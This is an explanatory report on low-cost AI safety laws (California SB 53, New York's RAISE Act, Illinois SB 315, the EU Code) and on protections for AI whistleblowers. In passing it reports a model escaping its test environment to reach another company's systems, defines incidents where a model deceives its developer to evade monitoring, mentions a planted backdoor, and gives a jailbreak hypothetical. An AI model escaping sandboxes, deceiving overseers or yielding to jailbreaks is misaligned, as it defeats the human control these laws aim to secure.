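# Pareto-Improving AI Safety Policies: Published Safety Frameworks, Whistleblower Protections and What They Cost

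## What makes a safety policy a Pareto improvement

A Pareto-improving AI safety policy lowers the risk from artificial intelligence and leaves nobody worse off. The term comes from welfare economics, which studies whether one state of affairs is better for society than another. In AI policy it has become a label for a small group of measures that supposedly have almost no drawbacks, above all laws that make AI companies publish their safety plans and laws that protect staff who report dangers. Some critics think these measures have larger drawbacks than they appear to. Others think they are too weak to be worth even small drawbacks.

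Both kinds of law deal mainly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which statutes often identify by how much computing was used to train them. A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It covers which dangers the developer tests for, such as help with making a biological weapon, and what the developer does if a test reveals one. Some developers wrote such documents before any law required them. A whistleblower is a worker who reports wrongdoing or danger, and whistleblower protection bars the employer from punishing that worker for reporting through a permitted channel, such as a state attorney general's office.

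### Two tests for a better policy

The strict standard is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Economic Analysis of Law* defines state x as better than state y if every person considers x at least as good as y and at least one person strictly prefers x.

Most real reforms have losers, so in 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a weaker test than Pareto improvement. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually do. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. According to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Kaldor thought that whether to pay the landowners was a political question on which economists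 had no special authority.

The difference is easy to see in numbers. Write *g* for each person's gain in dollars, counting a loss as negative. The Pareto test requires *g* ≥ 0 for everyone and *g* > 0 for at least one person. Kaldor-Hicks requires only that all the *g*s add up to more than zero. (Adding them up is safe as long as relative prices stay put. That is a fair assumption for a reporting duty on a handful of firms, and a poor one for a policy that would slow the whole AI industry.)

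Suppose a new rule costs AI developers $5 million a year in staff time and legal fees, and lowers the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster by one-tenth of a percentage point. Expected harm to the public then falls by $50 million a year. The gains exceed the losses by $45 million, so the rule passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, but it fails the Pareto test because developers end up $5 million poorer. It could pass the Pareto test if the government paid developers the $5 million out of taxes. Developers would break even and the public would be $45 million ahead, though each taxpayer would have to gain at least as much as their share of the bill. The rule could also pass if it gave developers a benefit worth $5 million to them, such as fewer of the accidents that lose customers.

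The choice of test matters a lot for AI because people disagree so widely about the $50 million. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at zero will think the rule wastes $5 million a year. That person would have no reason to object to a true Pareto improvement. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* makes a similar appeal, saying that views differ on whether and when AI could pose catastrophic risks and that disclosure could help show whether further regulation is warranted.

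### Why almost no law passes the strict test

A Pareto improvement must leave no one worse off, and a safety policy can affect many groups. Developers have to write the documents and face penalties if they get them wrong. Smaller developers may suffer more from the same duty. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, complained in a letter to a California senator that big companies have large legal teams while startups must pay for outside counsel. Users lose if a company delays a model or withholds it from their state. Taxpayers fund the office that reads the reports. Participants in the debate also say that a policy must not harm innovation, trade secrets or national competitiveness, each of which represents the interests of many people. A rule that cost firms no money could still fail to be a Pareto improvement if it exposed a training method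 to a competitor.

The economist Joseph Stiglitz went to Washington in 1993 to advise President Clinton, hoping to find Pareto improvements, changes that would help some people and hurt none. He found only a few. *The Private Uses of Public Interests* (Stiglitz 1998) describes many more changes that would hurt only a narrow group, such as a more efficient legal system, which might hurt lawyers. Stiglitz calls these near-Pareto improvements, and they often failed too. One plan would have let private firms bid for the right to upgrade public dams and sell the extra electricity at market prices. Existing customers would have kept all their cheap power, so the plan appeared to hurt no one. But they feared that once the government accepted market pricing, their own subsidy might be next, because no government can bind its successors to a promise.

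An AI developer can reason the same way about a disclosure law: the paperwork is light, but it may lead to more burdensome rules. Stiglitz doubted that such fears are usually sound, but some supporters of light AI rules openly want them as groundwork for further regulation. The legal researchers Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid overregulating for now while they build the capacity to regulate competently later, if the need becomes clear.

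Winter and Bullock use "win-win" as people in this debate usually do, for policies that would put a negligible burden on AI companies and have a negligible effect on innovation. They accept that taxpayers would pay for these policies, which already fails the strict test. They also concede smaller drawbacks, since publishing trade secrets would harm innovation and whistleblower protection could lead to a few more frivolous lawsuits from disgruntled former employees. Commentators at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, likewise call whistleblower protections "light-touch, innovation-friendly interventions", which is a claim that the burden is low rather than zero.

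So the working test is looser than Pareto's, requiring a clear safety gain at negligible cost to other aims. It is still stricter than Kaldor-Hicks. A rule that cost the industry $5 billion and saved the public $50 billion would pass Kaldor-Hicks but fail this test. The test's weakness is that it sets no threshold for "negligible". Five million dollars is 1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year and 0.01 percent for one that takes in $50 billion. The safety gain also needs checking, since a law that only made developers publish a page of good intentions would cost very little but do nothing for safety.

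### The safety-performance frontier

Whether a policy can improve safety without slowing development depends on where developers start. Suppose a company can finish a model in 100 days with a 2-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident, or in 110 days with a 1-in-1,000 chance, and current methods allow nothing better than either. Those two options lie on the safety-performance frontier, the set of best available combinations. A company that takes 110 days and still runs the 2-in-1,000 risk is inside the frontier, and could halve its risk without any delay. A company already on the frontier can reduce its risk only by taking longer, unless a policy moves the frontier, for instance by spreading a testing method that achieves the lower risk in 100 days.

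*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, uses the same picture, with "usefulness" in place of performance. Better safety techniques push the frontier outward. A bigger "safety budget", meaning more usefulness that the developer is willing to give up, moves the developer along the frontier. Redwood also warns that a developer under outside pressure will choose measures that satisfy whoever is applying it, and these may not be the ones that cut the most risk per dollar. Lawmakers have to pick measures in advance, partly for how easily outsiders can verify them, while companies lobby to change the text. A law can therefore make a company spend more on safety and still leave it inside the frontier.

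Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) say in *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* that their proposed mandate would push the Pareto frontier outward. Each developer of a frontier model would also have to release a miniature, 0.5 to 5 percent of the size and trained on the same data, so that outside researchers could develop safety techniques on the small model and apply them to the large one. The paper, by staff of the AI company Martian, puts the direct cost of a miniature with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) at $92,759, or about 0.1 percent of a frontier model's training budget. That figure covers computing and hosting, but not lawyers or the cost of what rivals might learn. The evidence that techniques carry over is encouraging but comes from models far smaller than frontier models. In one experiment, a fix that researchers found on a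 model with half a billion parameters also worked on models with 1.5 and 3 billion, where it cut the firing rate of a planted backdoor from about 100 percent to under 5 percent.

### The fight over SB 1047

Interest in cheap measures owes much to SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024 and that looked expensive to comply with. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training began, publish a redacted copy, and be able to shut the model down completely. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass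 casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million in damage. Violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety carried a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute ($10 million on $100 million of compute), and up to 30 percent ($30 million) for a repeat. The bill also protected whistleblowers, even where the developer had broken no law.

A company can budget for an auditor, but the cost of the release ban was harder to estimate because nobody could know beforehand how a court would interpret "unreasonable risk".

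Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Eminent researchers were also divided, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the supporters and Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among the critics (Fortune, 2024). Much of the opposition concerned harm to other aims. Meta wrote in a letter that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California" (quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, 2024). OpenAI (2024) told State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that national security was a federal matter.

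Legislators could remove some of the bill's alleged burdens by changing particular clauses. Andreessen Horowitz had objected that company officers would have to certify risks under penalty of perjury, that competitors could obtain confidential reports through public-records requests, and that the bill covered startups that merely adapted someone else's model. The final text had no perjury clause, exempted protocols and audit reports from public-records law, and set a $10 million threshold for treating a company that fine-tuned an existing model as a developer.

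Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Upadhyay and colleagues are partly right to blame worries about innovation for the veto. But in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected at least as much to which models the bill covered as to its effect on innovation. He wrote that the bill singled out models by size and cost, so it applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system and missed smaller models that might prove just as dangerous. He also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and wrote, "Safety protocols must be adopted."

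That left room for lighter measures. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had disagreed about SB 1047, but after the veto they jointly proposed four transparency measures in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. One would have developers tell the public when a model first reached a major new capability, without revealing how they achieved it. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* also describes surprising agreement between the bill's supporters and opponents on some individual proposals, including whistleblower protection, despite their bitter disagreement over the bill as a whole.

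Newsom, meanwhile, turned to a group of experts that included Li, one of the bill's critics. They wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* describes their approach as "trust but verify". Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed it. The law Newsom signed in September 2025 kept several parts of SB 1047, including the published safety document, the whistleblower protections, the duty to report safety incidents to the state and the plan for a public computing cluster. It dropped the shutdown requirement and the ban on risky releases. Maginative reported that OpenAI and Meta lobbied against SB 53 too.

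## What the laws on published safety frameworks require

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, mainly requires large AI developers to write down how they handle catastrophic risk and then do what they wrote. It does not include the release ban or the shutdown requirement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. In the Act's opening findings, archived with the full text as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators acknowledge that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but say that not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public.

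### Who has to comply

The Act classifies companies by computing power and revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later rounds of training. A company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a general-purpose model and another 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune it has therefore trained a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a large technology company cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

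Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer still has to publish a short report with each model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading people about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that concealed an incident would break the law but not risk the Act's fine.

California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update these definitions, but changing the numbers would take another act of the legislature. The numbers may well need changing, because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September 2025 bill analysis, points out that as training becomes more efficient, a developer may need less computing to build a model capable of catastrophic harm.

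The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or do something equally unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
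- evade the control of its developer or user.

A thousand unrelated thefts of $2 million each would not qualify, because no single incident reaches $1 billion. A billion-dollar cyberattack in which human hackers directed the model at every step apparently would not qualify either. The Act also excludes risks from information that people could get elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from falls in share prices.

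### How a company's own promises become binding

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. Four concern judging and reducing risk: the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company applies based on test results, its review of those results and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, and its use of outside assessors. The framework must also explain how the company protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering, identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and manages risk from its internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The remaining three subjects are administrative: how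 the framework incorporates national and international standards, when the company will update it, and what internal governance ensures that staff carry it out.

The Act sets no minimum on any of these subjects. It does not specify which tests to run or how dangerous a model has to be before the company must hold it back. According to the Assembly committee, a developer only has to say whether it deals with catastrophic risks and, if so, how.

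The laws work mainly by penalizing companies that break commitments they wrote themselves. Suppose a developer's framework says outside experts will test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, and the company skips the test to meet a launch date. California's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million. A rival whose framework contains no such commitment can lawfully skip the same test, as long as it truthfully describes how it uses outside assessors, however little it uses them. A cautious company lawyer would therefore want the framework to promise less. The main pressure to promise more comes from readers who complain that the framework is thin.

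*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), argues for letting companies decide what their frameworks contain because AI changes so quickly that premature rules could entrench ineffective policies, and because the companies hold much of the technical knowledge. Under this approach, developers design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. On this view, SB 53 is partly a way to collect evidence for later laws. The law relies more on trust than on verification, though, since it doesn't require a state office to approve a framework or an auditor to inspect whether a company follows it.

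A developer can also change its framework without anyone's permission. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that found its commitment to outside testing too slow could delete it and give its reasons, and the state could not fine the company for that decision. However, the company may not keep the commitment on its website and quietly ignore it.

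The Act also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban is not limited to the documents that the Act requires, so on its face it also covers blog posts and interviews. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

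Large developers can be fined for a missing or deficient document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a failure to follow their framework. The fine depends on severity and is capped at $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can bring a case. The Act does not define what counts as a single violation, so it is unclear whether a company that skipped the same promised test on three models would owe at most $1 million or $3 million.

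### Reports on new models and on internal use

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to fulfil their framework for that model. A company that already puts this information in a system card, a technical document often published with a model, does not need to write a separate report.

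Developers may black out parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The Act does not require them to send the full version to the state.

A company doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model until outsiders can use the model. The Assembly committee thought this gap important because the most serious risks may emerge well before release. A large developer must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months, unless it chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records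 requests. The Act requires a summary of "any assessment" but lets the company set, in its framework, how often and how thoroughly it assesses internal use.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The final statute recognizes four kinds of incident:

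1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

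Only the fourth kind can occur before anyone has come to harm, and the developer has to judge for itself whether the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model and nobody was injured, the developer would have no duty under this definition to report the theft. The Act's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, which also counts weight theft that damages property.

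The report is short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether internal use of the model was involved. The office must review reports from developers and may review those filed by members of the public. From January 1, 2027, it must send the legislature and the governor an annual report that combines the incidents and removes the names.

If the federal government adopts incident-reporting rules that are equivalent to California's or stricter, the office can designate them, and developers can then comply with the federal rules instead.

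### What the late amendments removed

SB 53 was a stronger bill in July 2025 than the one Newsom signed. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two technology trade groups, opposed it outright, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it. The September analysis attributes a long list of changes to these concerns, and a comparison with the same committee's July analysis shows what they meant in practice. Between mid-July and early September, legislators

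- dropped annual third-party audits, which would have checked from 2030 whether developers followed their own safety protocols;
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million;
- took away the attorney general's power to update by regulation which developers the law covered, and gave the Department of Technology its advisory role instead;
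- replaced public assessments of risk from internal use with the confidential summaries;
- added the good-faith exemption to the ban on false statements;
- barred cities and counties from passing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

They also narrowed the definition of an incident. The July bill covered any unauthorized access to a model's weights, whether or not it hurt anyone. It also covered a loss of control that caused only property damage or financial loss, and any use of deception by a model to get around its developer's controls outside a test, without requiring evidence that catastrophe had become more likely. Under that bill, the developer in the earlier example would have had to report the weight theft to the state within 15 days.

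Other cuts affected how much the documents reveal. The July bill called for a protocol "in specific detail", while the final Act requires a description of the developer's approach. Under the July bill, a developer that released a model despite a catastrophic risk would have had to publish its reasoning. It would also have had to disclose how much access outside assessors had before release and what limits it had placed on what they could say. The final Act requires it to disclose only the extent of the assessors' involvement.

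Some changes strengthened the bill. In July, a risk had to threaten more than 100 people to count as catastrophic, but the final threshold is 50. The July analysis also describes a duty to write, implement and publish the protocol. The later text adds the words "comply with", which makes it much harder for a company to argue that its framework is only a statement of intentions.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

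Two other states have since passed laws modeled on California's. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of SB 53 nearly word for word, including its computing and revenue thresholds and its four kinds of incident. So does the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final text. The European rules have a different origin. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out steps developers can take to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

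| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits and some other duties from January 1, 2028 | Rules since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the full duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
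| Safety framework | Public; describes the developer's approach | Public; describes "in detail" how the developer handles each subject | Public; describes the developer's approach | "State-of-the-art"; unredacted copy goes to the EU's AI Office |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| If life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
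| Required outside check | None | None | Annual independent audit | Independent evaluation of new models, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's 15 days, and it can also start earlier. California's period starts when the developer discovers an incident. New York's can start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot delay the deadline by prolonging its internal investigation. New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with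 the office every two years, naming their major owners, and pay a proportional share of its running costs. The office can write regulations and may consider further reporting requirements, a power that California gave to no agency. This makes the eventual cost of the New York law harder for companies to predict.

New York's law was also scaled back before it was final. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that became law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports. The final law lowered those maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

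Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, restores the audits that California had dropped and starts them two years earlier than California had planned. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out the annual audit as a significant step beyond the other two states. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms the signed law's dates and fines. Incident reports go to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

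Under the engrossed bill, the developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience with technical experts in frontier-model safety. It can see the unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. Its report covers whether the developer has substantially complied, where it deviated and why, and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The developer can be fined just for skipping the audit.

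An Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its framework, not whether the framework is good, so a developer with few commitments could pass easily. The audit still provides a check that California's law lacks. In California, the attorney general would have to learn of a broken commitment from the company's own documents, an incident report or an employee.

The EU Code also relies on frameworks that developers write themselves, but it controls more of their content. A signatory must define tiers of risk, justify the point at which it considers a risk acceptable, and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. Before putting a model on the market, it must identify and analyze the risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. At least every 12 months, it must also reassess the framework,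 including any occasions when it failed to follow the framework. It must give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of completing it.

Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for AI company staff from the evaluation group METR, compares the Code with SB 53. The Code covers harmful manipulation, which SB 53 does not. It recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release, and it requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators unless the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. Its incident rules are also broader. Signatories must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15. The five-day deadline applies to stolen model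 weights even if nobody is hurt. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that signatories must also look for incidents in media reports and research papers, and that their reports must include a root-cause analysis, whereas California asks for a short, plain statement.

The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed it. Meta declined, so it has to show compliance by other means. Companies that do not sign may get more requests for information, according to the European Commission's guidelines, as quoted by Kodama and Chen. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission promises to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Its powers include demanding information or access to a model and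 ordering a recall, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and Article 101 of the AI Act also lets it impose fines. AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that the Commission cannot enforce the rules until August 2027 for models that were already on the market when the rules took effect.

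## What the law protects when AI staff report a danger

Without required audits, the California attorney general's office may depend on employees to tell it that a developer has broken its safety framework. Employees can also spot dangers that no framework covers. Most US whistleblower law protects workers who report that their employer broke the law, but it does much less for those who report dangerous but legal conduct, which includes many of the things that worry AI staff.

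In a hypothetical case adapted from the Institute for Law & AI, a tester at an AI company finds that, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets around its safeguards), a new model gives very effective help with building conventional explosives and using them in attacks. The company releases the model anyway. SB 53 doesn't ban risky releases, and the company may not have broken any other law. The tester wants to warn the government without losing their job.

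### California's general law and its limits

Most companies that develop frontier models have their headquarters in California, so the state's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, matters more to them than any other. It applies to public and private employers in every industry. According to the text on FindLaw, an employer may not retaliate against an employee for reporting information to a government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that it reveals a violation of a statute or regulation. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal and employees whose relatives blew the whistle. An employer that retaliates owes the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, on top of other remedies.

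An employee can be wrong about the law and still be protected. In a case described by Plaintiff Magazine (2026), a worker named Contreras accused his employer, Green Thumb, of violating an equal-pay law he had misread. A jury found for him, the trial judge overturned the verdict on his whistleblower claim, and an appeals court restored it because his belief had been reasonable. This protection helps an AI tester who wrongly but reasonably thinks a release is illegal, but not one who thinks a release is dangerous and knows it is legal.

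Federal law doesn't close the gap, because no general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries and subjects, including railroads, food safety, nuclear energy and securities. Some of them protect people who report dangers that break no law. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* that the law protects railroad workers who report "a hazardous safety or security condition" and federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A government scientist who found the explosives problem could therefore have protection that the company's own tester lacks.

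An AI employee can sometimes rely on securities law, for instance if a publicly traded company misleads investors about its technology. Courts in many states also stop employers from firing people for reasons that violate a clearly established public policy, but workers can seldom predict how a court will apply that rule, even with a lawyer's help.

Two states have general whistleblower laws that go further than California's. Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that an employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". New York's law also covers dangers to the public and extends to contractors, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A tester in a company's Chicago or New York office may therefore be better protected than a colleague doing the same work in San Francisco.

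### Contracts and trade secrets

A worker with a legal right to report may still have signed a contract that appears to forbid it. In 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had made departing employees sign broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements or give up their vested equity (company shares they had already earned). Anyone who signed promised never to criticize OpenAI, even by citing public facts. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked with Dean Ball on transparency proposals, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign. After press coverage, OpenAI apologized and promised to drop the terms from future contracts.

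In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

Whistleblowers also wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which bars companies from using contracts to stop people reporting securities violations to it. Luskin reports in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that they alleged OpenAI's agreements had no exception for such reports and required staff to get the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower reward. OpenAI says it has since fixed the agreements. The complaint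 had to be about securities because no agency had a similar rule for AI safety.

US courts usually enforce the contracts that adults choose to sign. They sometimes refuse to enforce a nondisclosure agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but an employee can't count on that. Even a well-meaning company can cause this problem, because a cautious legal department may draft a very broad agreement.

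Trade-secret law is a separate obstacle that applies even to people who have signed nothing. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's weights would qualify, and so might the results of an unpublished safety test. Anyone who wrongfully discloses a trade secret can face a lawsuit or criminal charges. Section 1102.5 has an exception for trade secrets, so it does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who breaches trade-secret confidentiality.

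Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to whistleblowers who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only "for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The explosives tester suspects a danger but not a violation, so the immunity probably would not apply. The tester could describe the problem in general terms, but would take a legal risk by attaching the prompts and results that prove it.

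If a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could hire a rival's engineer to hand over the rival's trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. A public disclosure could also teach criminals how to reproduce a dangerous capability. These are the main ways a badly drafted whistleblower law could harm innovation or even safety, so much of the drafting work is in allowing staff to report a danger without exposing sensitive technical details.

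### What SB 53 added

SB 53 protects some employees who report a danger even when no law has been broken. The new Labor Code section 1107.1, as published by FindLaw, protects a "covered employee" who reports with reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. It also protects covered employees who report that the developer has violated SB 53.

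FindLaw's copy of the law defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI thinks this probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but courts may have to decide how broadly the definition applies. A broad reading could cover everyone in information security, because the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident, while a narrow one could cover only those members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. An engineer on the product team who discovers a danger by chance might well have no protection under either reading.

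SB 53 also helps other employees, because it made several kinds of corporate misconduct violations of state law, which any employee in California may report under section 1102.5. An accountant can therefore tell the attorney general that the company skipped a test its framework promised, or that it misled the public about catastrophic risk. Before SB 53, breaking a voluntary safety commitment was not in itself illegal, so an accountant who reported it might have had no protection.

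This link gives companies another reason to promise little, because a vague framework gives employees fewer breaches to report. Bullock and Arnold raised a similar concern in their comments on the draft of Newsom's expert report. The draft seemed to suggest protecting reports of dangerous but legal conduct only if the conduct broke company policy, and they warned that such a rule would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. SB 53 limits this problem by letting covered employees report a catastrophic danger regardless of what the framework promises.

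The danger still has to meet the Act's narrow definition of catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues describe a recent case in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An employee who had predicted this real loss of control would have qualified under SB 53 only if they also had grounds to foresee mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

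A covered employee may report a danger to the attorney general, a "federal authority", a supervisor, or another covered employee with power to investigate. The Act does not say whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. It does not protect people who go to the press, even if the danger is imminent. The Office of Emergency Services receives developers' incident reports, but it isn't on the list of recipients for employees' reports of dangers that break no law. Employees can report violations to it under section 1102.5. The attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger if no one has broken a law.

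Large frontier developers must also set up a "reasonable" process for covered employees to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

The Institute for Law & AI found a gap between this process and the rest of the section. An employee can use the internal channel on a good-faith belief, but the ban on retaliation covers only reports made with reasonable cause. The Act also does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify anonymous reporters. If a company identifies and retaliates against an employee who sincerely reported a hunch with little evidence, the employee has no claim under the new section, despite having used the channel properly.

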